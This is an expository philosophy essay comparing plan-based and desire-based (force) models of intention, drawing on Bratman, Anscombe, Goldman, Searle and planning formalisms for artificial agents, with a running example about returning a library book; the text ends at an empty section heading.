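# Intentions as Hierarchical Plans and as Motivational Forces

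## What is in dispute when an intention is called a plan or a force?

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. A person who intends to post a letter this afternoon no longer wonders whether to post it, though she may still wonder where the nearest letterbox is. Philosophers, psychologists and builders of artificial agents have described this state in two main ways. Some take an intention to be a plan that the agent has adopted, with a goal, steps towards it and provisions for what may go wrong. Others explain action by the balance of desires, which push people with different strengths and often in different directions. The most influential plan view is the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory (1987), in which intentions are elements of partial plans, which leave some times or means open. The force view is close to the psychologist Kurt Lewin's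 field theory, which represents a person's situation as a field of forces, and to the desire-belief account in philosophy, which treats an intention as a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it.

### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

A belief represents how things are. If someone believes that the library shuts at one o'clock and it shuts at noon, her belief is wrong and she should correct it. A desire represents how she would like things to be, and when the world does not match it, the world would have to change. Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, points out that intentions have the same direction of fit as desires, so direction of fit cannot distinguish the two. The usual answer is that someone who intends to do something is also settled on doing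 it. Brozzo gives the example of a bus that leaves at ten past three. Someone can want to catch it and also want to potter about until a quarter past without being irrational. But someone who intends to catch it, and knowingly intends to potter about until a quarter past as well, is making a mistake.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers broadly agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, in a thin sense of "want" whose basic sign is trying to get the thing. A man who visits a dull relative out of duty wants to go in this sense, even though the visit doesn't appeal to him. Philosophers disagree about whether desire, perhaps combined with some beliefs, is enough to constitute an intention.

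An intentional action is something a person does on purpose. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads Elizabeth Anscombe's monograph *Intention* (1957) as primarily an account of intentional action. Acting on purpose takes more than behaviour with a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) borrows Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider crossing a table. The spider controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose, but a human agent commonly also adopts the goal after weighing her options and knows what she is doing and why. People can also do something intentionally without intending it. In a case that goes back to Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He intends to pump water and neither intends nor wants the household's deaths, but many philosophers would say that he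 poisons them intentionally.

Intentions also differ in when the action is to happen. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguished the future-directed intention to start one's car later today from the present-directed intention to start it now. He thought that theory should begin with the future-directed kind, partly because it sounds strained to say "I intend to start the car" while turning the key. Anscombe had begun with the action itself. The starting point affects the dispute because someone who has decided what to do this afternoon but is not yet doing anything about it looks like the owner of a plan, whereas someone in the middle of acting looks more like a body moved by motives. Brozzo holds that "future-directed" and "present-directed" describe stages of one intention rather than two kinds of state. If a person intends to raise her arm in ten minutes, and ten minutes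 later realises that the time has come, the same intention acquires the motivational force to start the movement and then keeps it going.

Bratman noted that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, or the state of mind of someone who has such a plan. He used it for the state of mind. A recipe is a plan in the abstract sense, a known way of achieving something, and people can admire it or find it too complicated without any thought of following it. An agent who adopts a plan is committed to carrying it out. Plans are also usually bigger than single intentions. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) contrasts an intention to visit Japan, which needs subordinate intentions about tickets and hotels, with an intention to have a glass of Californian cabernet, which may need none.

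Plan and force models both take an intention to be a state of mind, but some philosophers reject this. Michael Thompson, following Anscombe, holds that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, however faintly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to see what this means for someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, since blinking requires no preparation. The view also has difficulty with a walker who intends to take the shortest way home but has already taken a wrong turn. She can no longer do what she intends, yet the intention still seems to explain where she is walking.

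### Ana and the library book

Ana intends to return a library book before noon. She will take the bus, or walk if the bus is late. On the way to the stop she passes a café she likes and feels tempted to go in.

Described as a plan, Ana's morning has the goal of returning the book to the library before noon. Under that goal are the steps of getting to the stop, riding the bus and handing the book over. The plan does not include coffee. One step depends on a condition, since Ana will walk if the bus is late. She relies on background knowledge, such as where the stop is and how long the walk takes. She has not settled some details, such as whether to queue at the desk or use the returns slot.

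The same morning can also be described in terms of competing desires. Ana wants to be rid of the book and to avoid a fine, but she also wants coffee and a warm seat. Each desire inclines her to act with a certain motivational strength, and these strengths change along the way. Her desire to stop at the café grows when she smells the coffee, and her desire to get to the library grows as noon approaches. On a simple force model, she does whatever her strongest desire inclines her to do. On a vector model, the desires also have directions and add up to a resultant, so she might slow down or veer towards the café door even though she still goes to the library.

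An observer who sees Ana walk past the café learns very little about which description is right. A plan theorist will conclude that she kept to her plan, and a force theorist that the library had the stronger pull. Both can also explain her going into the café. Comparing the models therefore requires evidence beyond where she ends up.

### What a model of intention has to explain

One matter in dispute is how intentions control conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of someone who wants clean teeth and believes that this requires a dentist. Her desire and belief do not move her to go until she intends to. A model has to account for this last step. It also has to identify the reason she acted on. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person may have two desires that would each make sense of the same trip, and act on only one of them. Larry goes to the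 barber's, where he could get a haircut or a bottle of cream soda. He wants both, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson's explanation was that the desire for the haircut, with the matching belief, caused the trip and the desire for soda did not. Force models explain action as caused by desires, so this is evidence that they are at least partly right, though it does not show that control depends only on the strength of desire.

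Intentions are also stable. Having decided on the library, Ana does not reconsider at every street corner. Bratman at first also called this tendency "inertia", a word he took from Gilbert Harman, so the plan view has borrowed from physics too. Makowski thinks stability and inertia are different. Inertia is the passive tendency to stay as one is unless something intervenes, while a reasonably stable intention also involves a readiness to reconsider when circumstances call for it. If Ana hears that the library has flooded and keeps walking, her intention has inertia but not reasonable stability. A force model can represent persistence as a desire that stays strong, but its defenders must then explain why she does not simply weigh everything afresh when she smells coffee.

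Intentions also prompt further reasoning about means. Once Ana has decided to go to the library, she faces the question of how to get there. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman describes prior partial plans as posing such problems and filtering the possible solutions. Ana has already settled on noon, for example, so she rules out a route that would get her there at two o'clock. Desires can also prompt reasoning about means, as when Ana works out how she would pay for a coffee. But as long as she merely wants the coffee, she can leave that problem unsolved without any failing.

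Plans and desires seem to differ most in how consistent they must be. In his 1984 paper, Bratman calls a person's intentions weakly consistent if they could all fit into one plan that is free of internal contradiction. They are strongly consistent, relative to the person's beliefs, if they could all fit into a plan that is also consistent with those beliefs. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but intending both would be a fault.

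Bratman then used this demand to argue that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Suppose a player sits at two video games, one for each hand, and tries to hit a difficult target in each. There is a reward for hitting either target, but he knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. Trying for both is a sensible strategy. If he hits target 1 through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if that required an intention to hit target 1, then by symmetry he would also have to intend to hit target 2, and the two intentions together would be inconsistent with what he knows. Since the player is not being irrational, Bratman concludes that he does not have both intentions, and so that he can hit a target intentionally without intending to hit it. In Bratman's later treatment, a "guiding desire" steers each hand. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies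 states that resemble intentions. The proposal also returns some control of action to desire, which is a notable concession from the leading plan theorist.

Conflict and temptation are harder for plan models to explain. Ana still wants coffee after deciding to go to the library, so a model has to describe someone who is settled and still torn. It should also distinguish two ways of giving in. Ana may go into the café while judging that she ought to be on the bus, which philosophers call akrasia. Or her judgement may shift at the door, so that she does what she now thinks best but fails to stick to what she decided. Richard Holton, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that people prepare for such shifts by forming resolutions, which are intentions to remain firm in their intentions. The picture of competing pulls easily describes the struggle at the door, but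 it is less clear what in that picture corresponds to the resolution she has broken.

Finally, a model needs to explain how an agent guides a movement while it is happening, because causing a movement is not sufficient for carrying out an action. In another of Davidson's cases, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be free of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he does not let go intentionally. Replacing the desire with an adopted plan does not solve the problem by itself, because a plan could unnerve him too. Some of the guidance may lie outside anything the agent can reason with. *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* argues that motor representations, which specify movements for the body to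 carry out, represent outcomes much as intentions do but cannot serve as premises or conclusions in practical reasoning. For example, Ana can reason about whether to catch the bus, but she places her foot on its step without reasoning her way through the movement.

### Content, causal power and rational demands

People who call an intention a plan and people who call it a force are often answering different questions. They may be asking what an intention represents, what gives it the power to cause action, or which demands of rationality apply to someone who has it. These questions are easy to confuse because the word "intention" covers all of them. One can say both that Ana's intention has a branching plan as its content and that all its power comes from desire.

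Plan models have the most to offer on the content of intentions. Brozzo compares two people on their way to a concert in a horse-drawn carriage. One intends to go to the concert and has settled on the carriage as a means; the other intends to go by carriage or not at all. Their journeys look the same, but if the horse goes lame, the first will look for a taxi and the second will go home. The strength of their motivation does not explain this difference. A force theorist can accommodate it by letting desires have structured objects, so that Ana wants to carry out the whole plan, including the walk if the bus is late. Structured content therefore does not refute a force model, but the model must include more than a list of strengths.

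A plan in the abstract sense, like a recipe, has no causal power to move anyone to act, however detailed it is. Plan theorists say that the agent's commitment to the plan supplies this power. In *The Volitive and The Executive Function Of Intentions*, Lumer objects that accounts in Bratman's style focus on the executive function of intentions, their role in getting things done, and neglect an older "volitive" function, which is to combine the agent's motives, preferences and perhaps feelings about an action into a stand on what she wants. He argues that an intention must fulfil both functions. If he is right, a plan model and a force model may each describe only one of them.

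A disagreement remains, and it is clearest when desires are evenly matched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone who finds a holiday in Daytona Beach and one in Poughkeepsie equally desirable. She settles on Daytona Beach and then starts looking at hotels there. For Bratman, being settled is a state distinct from her desires and beliefs, and it makes her behave differently from a twin who has the same desires and the same view of the two towns but has not yet chosen. A defender of the desire-belief account has to explain the difference through desires and beliefs alone. Perhaps the choice gave her a new belief about where she will be in August, or a new desire not to deliberate again. The two sides conflict mainly over whether such additions can always do what the decision seems to do.

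The plan and force views also differ over the demands of rationality. On the dominant view among philosophers, as Yaffe (2022) describes it in *What is an intention?*, intentions are mental representations of future states, subject to distinctive norms, and complying with those norms saves people from reopening settled questions and lets them coordinate with themselves and others. This definition covers content and norms but leaves out force. The norm of means-end coherence, for example, requires people to fill in a plan with the means they believe necessary, in time to carry it out. Suppose it is 11:40, the bus has not come, and Ana believes she must start walking now to reach the library by noon. She can rationally start walking or give up on arriving by noon, but she cannot rationally keep both the goal and the belief without forming an intention to walk. A bare force model predicts which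 of these three outcomes will occur, but it cannot class the third as a mistake.

A force theorist may answer that we can do without the thought. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have argued that special requirements of coherence on intentions are a myth, and that there are only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. On their view, if Ana should be walking, it is because of the fine or because the next reader is waiting for the book. Bratman himself treats the matter as open. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he asks why consistency, means-end coherence and stability should count as norms of rationality at all, and whether a planning agent who reflected on them would keep them.

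## What does an intention contain if it is a plan?

On the plan view, Ana's intention to return her library book is structured like a tree, with the goal at the top and more specific steps below. Each step is paired with the knowledge Ana relies on in taking it.

- Return the book to the library before noon
  - Get to the library
    - Walk to the bus stop (*relies on:* where the stop is)
    - If the bus comes by 11:40, ride it (*relies on:* which bus goes to the library, and how long it takes)
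    - If it has not come by 11:40, walk (*relies on:* the way on foot, and how long it takes)
  - Hand the book over, at the desk or through the returns slot (*relies on:* the library's being open)

A lower step serves the one above it, so Ana walks to the stop to get to the library. Steps on the same level usually follow one another in time, but the two journeys are alternatives, so only one will happen. In *Hierarchical inclusion*, part of a textbook on planning, the roboticist Steven LaValle describes how one plan can enter a larger plan as a single action, as a computer program calls a subroutine. Doing this repeatedly produces a tree of plans. The smaller plan must be certain to end, because the larger one can't continue until it does. Without the 11:40 cut-off, Ana's plan to wait for the bus would keep her at the stop all day if the bus were cancelled.

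"Before noon" is part of what she intends, but it is a condition on the whole errand rather than a step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has similar cases, such as intending not to be hit by a car on the way home, or intending to have either a drink with dinner or dessert but not both. In *Dynamic intention structures I*, Hunsberger and Ortiz (2008) present a notation for artificial agents that plan together. It has a separate field for such conditions, alongside fields for the agent who holds the intention, the type of act, the details still to be settled, and the subsidiary tasks.

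It is less obvious what kind of thing belongs at the top. Hunsberger and Ortiz treat every intention as an intention that something be the case, so intending to rent a car is intending that one has rented a car. Philosophers such as Michael Thompson object that people intend to do things. Someone who says "I intend that I will have got home" seems not to mind how it comes about. Suppose a neighbour finds a book Ana has to return and takes it back before noon. This fulfils Ana's intention if she intended only that the book be back by noon, but if she intended to return it, the neighbour has only made her intention pointless. One can keep the "that" form by including her own action in it, so that she intends that the book get back through her returning it.

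### Where the tree came from

Anscombe found an ordered structure in action by asking an agent "Why?" and then asking the same about each answer. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's presentation of her example, a man at a pump is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is replenishing the house's supply. If he is also part of a plot to poison the household, the series has one more answer. Anscombe held that each description in such a series gives an intention in the action as the previous one describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* imagines that the man is also clicking out a steady rhythm and making a funny shadow on the rock behind him. These descriptions are true of him too, but they normally have no place in the series because he isn't pumping for the sake of the rhythm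 or the shadow.

For Anscombe, the questions end when the agent says what is desirable about the thing he wants. Ana is walking to the stop to catch the bus, catching the bus to return the book, and returning the book to avoid wasting money on a fine. The tree stops at the goal she would name if asked what she intends, so her answers continue past the top of it. Anscombe also insisted that she was describing an order, not a psychological process. It would be absurd to treat such reasoning, set out in full, as a report of what passes through someone's head. So the tree can be accurate even if Ana never thought it through step by step.

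Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, wanted a process that runs inside the organism. Their opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, discusses Edwin Guthrie's objection to Edward Tolman's claim that a rat builds a map of its surroundings. Guthrie said that this leaves the rat "buried in thought", because a map with food marked on it does not explain why the rat goes to the food. Miller and colleagues agreed with Tolman about the map but thought Guthrie had found a real gap between knowledge and action. They called the organism's stored picture of itself and its world the Image, and they introduced the Plan to bridge the gap.

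Their basic unit of behaviour was the test-operate-test-exit unit, or TOTE. Someone hammering a nail tests whether its head sticks up. If it does, she hits it and tests again, and when the head is flush she moves on. The "operate" phase can itself contain TOTEs, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down, so the units form a hierarchy. Hammering is still a stock example. In *Plan Elements*, Gordon and Hobbs (2017) describe a workman who pounds in one nail after another, where each step of the repetition is itself a repetition. The TOTE adds to Anscombe's series a rule for when a step is over. At the bus stop, Ana tests for the bus and for the time, and the result determines which branch she takes.

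The philosopher Alvin Goldman drew a different kind of tree in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). At the bottom is something the agent does with her body, and each upward line means "and thereby". For example, a man moves his head, thereby indicates a refusal, and thereby declines a nomination. Moving his head also upsets his glasses, and declining the nomination disappoints his followers and breaks a long-standing tradition. Goldman called the relation between these acts level-generation and distinguished several types. The link to upsetting the glasses is causal, the link to indicating a refusal depends on a convention, and the link to breaking the tradition depends only on the circumstances. Critics found counterexamples to his formal definition of the relation, but these don't undermine the everyday use of "thereby".

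An act tree cannot replace Ana's plan, because everything in the tree happens in one doing, whereas she walks to the stop at one time and hands over the book at another. The tree also includes things nobody intended, like knocking over the glasses. The two kinds of tree do fit together at the lower steps of a plan, since Ana pushes the book through the slot, thereby returns it, and thereby avoids the fine. Goldman thought these were distinct acts. He argued that flipping a switch can cause a light to go on, but turning on the light does not cause the switch to flip, so the two cannot be the same. Anscombe and Davidson thought there was one action with several descriptions, and a plan theorist can accept either view.

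Goldman's general outlook matters more to the dispute between the plan and force views of intention. Bratman cites him as a representative of the desire-belief account, and Goldman holds that a plan of action consists of a want and beliefs about which acts would generate which. So someone can accept a detailed tree of ends and means without accepting that intention is a state distinct from desire and belief.

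Two later writers tied intentions more closely to the sciences of the mind. Todd (1971), in *Intentions and Programs*, connected intentions with plans and took the plans to be programs of the kind that Miller and colleagues had proposed. A program can easily express branches like Ana's, as well as loops. The philosopher Myles Brand wanted the theory of action to be continuous with cognitive science and motivational psychology. A 1987 review of his book *Intending and Acting* called this ambition "rather audacious". Brand took plans and scripts from cognitive science. A script, as Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used the word in the 1970s, is a stored outline of a familiar sequence of events, such as sitting down in a restaurant, ordering, eating and paying. Scripts help to explain how a plan can be short. Ana does not need to work out what happens at a library desk, because she remembers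 the routine. But a script only represents how such visits usually go, and she has it even when she does not intend to visit a library.

### The late bus and partial functions

Bratman's remark that a plan in the abstract might be a partial function from circumstances to actions is easiest to understand with the bus. A function assigns exactly one output to each input it covers. A partial function leaves some inputs without any output. Part of Ana's plan would look like this:

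- at the stop, bus arrives by 11:40 → board it
- at the stop, 11:40 and no bus → start walking
- inside the library with the book → hand it over

LaValle (2020), in *A plan*, makes the same point about robots and other decision-makers. A plan may be a sequence of actions, but when future states are unpredictable, it can give the action as a function of the state. Ana does not need to know whether the bus will be late, because her plan has an entry for either case. The function is undefined for a burst water main that closes the road, so if that happens she will have to work out what to do.

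A plan is consistent, on Bratman's test, only if the whole of it could be realised. Plans with branches seem to fail this test, since Ana cannot both ride to the library and walk the same journey. Bratman avoids the problem by counting a conditional intention as realised when its condition does not hold. If the bus comes on time, Ana's intention to walk if it is late counts as realised even though she does not walk. Without some such rule, every plan with exclusive alternatives would be inconsistent. But the rule has an odd result: when the bus is on time, this intention counts as realised even if Ana would have gone to the café had the bus been late.

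The function also leaves out what the actions are for. Suppose Ben makes the same trip with a library book of his own, but his goal is to see a friend who works there, and the book is his excuse. His function could have exactly the same entries as Ana's. Then both see a notice at the stop that the library is accepting returns only at the town hall today. Ana will go to the town hall and Ben will go to the library. Neither function has an entry for the notice, so each person decides what to do by working down from their goal. The functions would differ if we enlarged them to cover the notice and every other surprise, but nobody works out that many entries in advance, and the tree explains why the new entries would differ.

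### Recipes and adopted plans

Ana could also get to the library by cycling along the canal or asking for a lift, and she could describe either route in as much detail as her plan to take the bus. She knows these routes as recipes but has not adopted them as plans. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack describe an architecture for artificial agents that stores recipes and adopted plans separately. They suggest treating the recipes, which make up a "plan library", as the subset of the agent's beliefs about which actions would be useful for achieving which effects under which conditions.

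A recipe differs from an adopted plan, even when the two have the same content. A reader of crime novels may know every step of a bank robbery without intending to commit one. Adding the line "and I am going to do all this" will not turn her knowledge into an intention, since she can entertain that line too, as part of the story. Commitment has to lie in her relation to the content. Bratman and colleagues describe it by the plan's role in further reasoning. An agent who plans to attend a meeting has to work out how to get there, rules out options that conflict with attending, and can make other arrangements on the assumption that she will be there.

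In Anscombe's example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Yet the two lists might contain exactly the same words. Philosophers since John Searle have usually taken the example to be about belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Anscombe was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it correctly and by intentionally doing it. On either reading, the words on a list do not settle whether the list is a record or an expression of intention.

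A recipe can be wrong in the way that a belief can. If Ana thinks the canal path takes ten minutes and it takes thirty, she has a bad recipe, whether or not she ever cycles. If she adopts a good plan for catching the bus and then forgets to leave the house, her beliefs about routes are fine, but she has failed to execute the plan.

### What a plan leaves open

People seldom work out an adopted plan in full before they begin. Miller and colleagues gave the example of someone who decides, while brushing his teeth, to answer a neglected pile of letters after lunch. He doesn't list the correspondents or draft the replies. At first he needs only the name of the activity, and he fills in the details when the time comes, looking up facts and hunting for stamps as he needs them.

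Bratman and colleagues distinguish two ways a plan can be partial. It is partial in time if it covers some periods and not others. Their agent plans to give a lecture until noon, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and later fetch her child from school, but she has not decided what to do between the meeting and leaving for the school. A plan is partial in structure if it specifies an end but leaves some of the means open. The same agent has decided to buy the book but not which way to walk to the shop, or whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard.

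Structural partiality affects which plans are consistent with each other. An agent who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can consistently plan to buy the book if she has left the method of payment open, but not if she plans to pay in cash. Some earlier planning programs, such as Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, also used partial plans (a method related to hierarchical task networks), but only as intermediate stages toward a finished plan. Bratman and colleagues wanted their agent to act on plans that were still partial.

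An open detail also needs careful handling in logic. In a simplified version of Hunsberger and Ortiz's notation, Alice's intention to rent a car, with no particular car in mind, is

Intends(Alice, ∃x (Car(x) ∧ Rents(Alice, x))).

The symbol ∃x means "there is some x". If ∃x came before "Intends", the formula would mean that there is a particular car that Alice intends to rent, which there isn't. But if ∃x stays inside Alice's intention, no formula for Bob's intention to drive the same car can refer to that x. Hunsberger and Ortiz solve this by giving the intention an identifier and the open detail a name, so that the formulas for both intentions can refer to "the car in that plan" before anyone has chosen one. They also separate details that the agent is free to settle from those that someone else will settle, as when Alice intends to rent whatever car Zoe selects.

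These open details differ from the gaps in a partial function. Ana's plan already includes the step of handing over the book, and she knows she has yet to choose between the desk and the returns slot. She has never thought about a burst water main, so her plan has no step for her to fill in for that case.

### Background knowledge and the lowest level

The short notes beside the steps of Ana's tree could easily be longer. She relies on the bus running on a road, the book staying in one piece, and the library floor holding her weight. Including all these assumptions would make her plan enormous, but without any of them it is hard to see how the steps connect.

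Anscombe offers a partial test of what a plan contains. If someone is doing one thing in order that another should happen, he must treat "But if you do that, the other thing won't happen" as incompatible with his having that intention. Suppose a passenger tells Ana that their bus no longer goes anywhere near the library. If she believes this, she can stay in her seat, but not in order to get to the library. Her plan therefore depends on her belief about the route. But the test also applies to the library floor, since she could not walk in to return a book if she believed the floor would give way. The test therefore shows what a plan depends on, which is more than what the plan contains.

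Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), argued that such a list could never be completed. An intention makes sense only together with a network of other beliefs, desires and intentions, and each of these depends on more. He thought that tracing these dependencies eventually leads to abilities, habits and ways of coping that do not represent anything, which he called the Background. Ana's belief that the stop is in a certain street is part of the network, while her ability to walk there belongs to the Background. On Searle's view, she can also be ready for a firm floor without believing that it is firm. Her surprise if it gave way might seem to require at least a tacit belief, but on his view it shows this readiness.

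It seems best to keep the plan fairly small. The 11:40 cut-off belongs in the plan because it decides between two branches. Ana's estimate of how long the walk takes is a belief she used to set the cut-off. If she learns that the walk takes twenty-five minutes, she corrects the belief and has a reason to move the cut-off, but her commitment to returning the book doesn't change. Bratman and colleagues similarly put recipes among the agent's beliefs. The firmness of the floor never comes up in her reasoning, so Searle's Background is a reasonable place for it.

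The same question arises about movements at the bottom of the tree. Todd described a hierarchy of programs that runs from the level of ordinary talk down to the nervous system. He argued that below some threshold in this hierarchy, people can still describe what is going on but can no longer speak of intentions. For example, Ana intends to board the bus, but she does not intend to fire the particular nerve cells in her leg that she must fire to board it.

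The threshold depends on the criterion. One criterion is Anscombe's question "Why?", which doesn't apply to an action if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that." If someone asks Ana why she led with her left foot, she will probably say that she hadn't noticed, so the choice of foot falls below the threshold. Hunsberger and Ortiz instead separate basic acts, which a capable agent can perform directly in the right circumstances, from complex ones, which need a recipe. Getting on a bus is close to basic for Ana, but someone learning to walk again after a stroke may have to plan the movement of each foot, so the lowest level varies from person to person and can shift with practice.

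Searle discussed such a shift in learning to ski. A beginner follows instructions about where to put his weight. Searle argued that an expert's body takes over and the instructions drop out, rather than being followed faster or unconsciously. Others would say that the expert still represents the movement, perhaps in the motor representations that reasoning cannot use. Either answer is a problem for the simple view that intentions are programs. If Searle is right, some of what guides an action is not a program. If Todd is right that the programs continue below the threshold, then controlling behaviour is not enough to make a program an intention, since the lower ones control behaviour too.

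## Why would an agent need plans as well as desires?

The planning theory that Bratman (1987) set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* is the best-known attempt to show that people need more than desires and beliefs. Yet Ana's desires and beliefs seem enough to get her to the library. She wants to be rid of the book and avoid a fine, and she believes that the bus goes there. At each choice, she could consult her desires and beliefs afresh and do whatever they favoured.

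### Limited time and the need to coordinate

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people bother with intentions for the future when they could cross each bridge as they come to it. His answer rests on four premises:

1. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so people can do only a little of it at the moment of action.
2. People need to coordinate what they do at different times, and to coordinate with one another.
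3. Settling some matters in advance, in partial plans that they then rely on, helps them to do both.
4. Ordinary desires and beliefs do not play the same roles.

If all four are true, people have good use for a state of being settled that differs from wanting and believing.

An agent needs plans partly because she has limited time to deliberate. When the bus doors open, Ana has no time to compare every way of spending the morning, but she can act on what she worked out at breakfast. An agent who could deliberate instantly would not need this help, but she might still need plans to coordinate. Suppose two such agents want to meet and would be equally happy with either of two cafés. Their desires don't determine which café to go to, so they have to settle on one and stay with it. Bratman noted in his 1984 paper that planning occasionally involves settling on one of several equally attractive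 options in this way. He called the general ability to settle on coordinating plans a kind of universal means, because it is useful to people with very different goals.

The fourth premise is the contested one, because defenders of the desire-belief account think the right desires and beliefs could play every role that plans play. In 1984 Bratman described his argument against them as indirect. He would develop a theory that treats intentions as distinct states, and its plausibility would count against the desire-belief account. The argument also moves from the claim that such states would be useful to the conclusion that people have them, a step that needs support from the way people reason once they have made a decision.

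### From a decision to further decisions

In a 1992 example, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to get from his hotel to the airport. He does not consider the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to see an old friend then. He can still take a cab or a bus afterward, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

In this example, he chooses by weighing his desires, but two earlier intentions determine what he weighs. He faces the question because he intends to fly, and he rules out the limousine because he intends to meet his friend. If he merely wanted to see his friend, that desire would count against the limousine, perhaps heavily, but the limousine would remain an option. Bratman says that intentions give "framework reasons", which shape a decision without being weighed as further considerations. He thinks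 these reasons have authority because the practice of planning as a whole helps people to satisfy their rational desires.

This role explains the three demands Bratman makes on plans. The first is consistency. Someone's plans should fit together, and it should be possible to carry them all out if his beliefs are true. The second is means-end coherence, under which a plan needs to be only as complete as the agent believes it must be at the time. Bratman can leave open on Friday how he will reach the airport, but not on Sunday evening. The third is stability, because plans that people constantly reconsidered would neither save them time nor let others rely on them.

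The demand for means-end coherence distinguishes intentions from desires. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, observes that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to an end that one merely desires. But the demand has limits even for intentions. Bratman describes a skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot. He need not form a separate intention to stop on that foot. His plans can stay at the level of detail that suits his skills, so the demand cannot be that people intend every necessary part of what they intend.

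### Basketball or the paper

Consistency separates plans from desires more sharply. A man who knows that he can't both play basketball and finish a paper today can choose the paper and still want to play. But if he intends to do both, his plan requires something he believes is impossible. He might promise his teammates that he will play and his editor that he will finish the paper, and at least one of them would then make arrangements around something he won't do.

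According to Bratman, people form intentions for the future largely to coordinate, which is hard to do with plans that cannot all be carried out. Desires do not serve this purpose. They can usefully reflect what is attractive about each option, including the ones a person will have to give up.

The demand that intentions be consistent with beliefs does not require people to believe that they will succeed. Bratman imagines intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle. He may well forget, so he does not believe that he will stop. But he does not believe that he won't either, so his intention is consistent with his beliefs.

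A long list of plans poses a problem even for this weaker demand. Suppose Ana intends to do each of thirty errands this month but believes, from experience, that she won't finish them all. Sam Shpall calls this kind of puzzle the calendar paradox, and Bratman acknowledges the complication in the notes to *Rational Planning Agency*. Ana does not seem irrational, and crossing out an errand at random would not improve her plans. So the demand probably needs exceptions for large collections of plans, although it still holds for the basketball player's two plans.

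### Three versions of a video game

Bratman used consistency to attack what he called the Simple View, on which doing something intentionally always requires intending to do it. He built up to his counterexample through three cases.

In the first case, a player guides a missile towards a target in a difficult video game. He is skilled but doubts that he will hit it. He hits it in the way he was trying to, and stops because he sees that he has succeeded. He has hit the target intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, and nothing in the case contradicts this, since his doubt does not make that intention inconsistent with his beliefs.

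In the second case he plays two separate games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He hits target 1 just as intentionally as before, so on the Simple View he intends to hit it. He tries equally hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must intend to hit that too. This doesn't yet create a problem for the Simple View, because he could have hit both.

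In the third case, the machines are linked and shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He knows this and again decides to play both games, which can be sensible. If, for example, he has an independent one-in-five chance of hitting each target, playing one game gives him a 20 per cent chance of the reward. Playing both gives him a 32 per cent chance, even though the machines shut down in the 4 per cent of cases where he would have hit both. Suppose that he now hits target 1 through skill. By the reasoning of the second case, the Simple View implies that he intended to hit each target. This time it would be irrational to have both intentions, yet his strategy is sensible, so Bratman rejects the Simple View. He suggests that the player may instead intend to *try* to hit each target, or to hit each one if he can.

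Bratman considers three objections. The first is that consistency applies only to intentions for the future. But if the player planned these games at breakfast, his intentions still coordinate his day when he sits down to play. The second is that the prize justifies having inconsistent intentions. Bratman answers that the player improves his chances by trying for both targets, which does not require him to intend outright to hit each. The third is that the player intentionally hits one of the two targets, but does not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. That would be right if he had fired a single shot at two targets close together, without enough skill to aim at one of them. In the linked games, though, each hand follows its own target, and he stops because he sees that he has hit target 1.

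The argument still depends on a difference between trying to hit something and intending to hit it. Anscombe said that trying to get something is the basic sign of wanting it, and one might think the same of intending. Bratman replies that intentions have other signs. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would treat hitting target 2 as ruled out, and he does not. This reply depends on the demand that intentions be consistent. Someone who thinks the demand mistaken can keep the Simple View and conclude that a rational person may have intentions he knows he cannot fulfil together. Hugh McCann raised an early version of this doubt in 1991.

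Bratman uses the term "motivational potential" to describe the gap between what a person intends and what he does intentionally. An intention's motivational potential is whatever a person can do intentionally in the course of carrying it out, which can include side effects. For example, a runner intends to complete a marathon and knows that this will wear down his trainers, which are a family heirloom. He may wear them down intentionally, but he does not intend to, and one sign of this is that he never looks for ways to do it. Bratman admits that the term marks the gap without explaining it. An explanation would have to list the conditions under which an action counts as intentional. For cases like the video game, he suggests that an action is intentional if the agent wants to do it, intends to try for that reason, and succeeds through his skill in the way he was trying to.

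### When to think again

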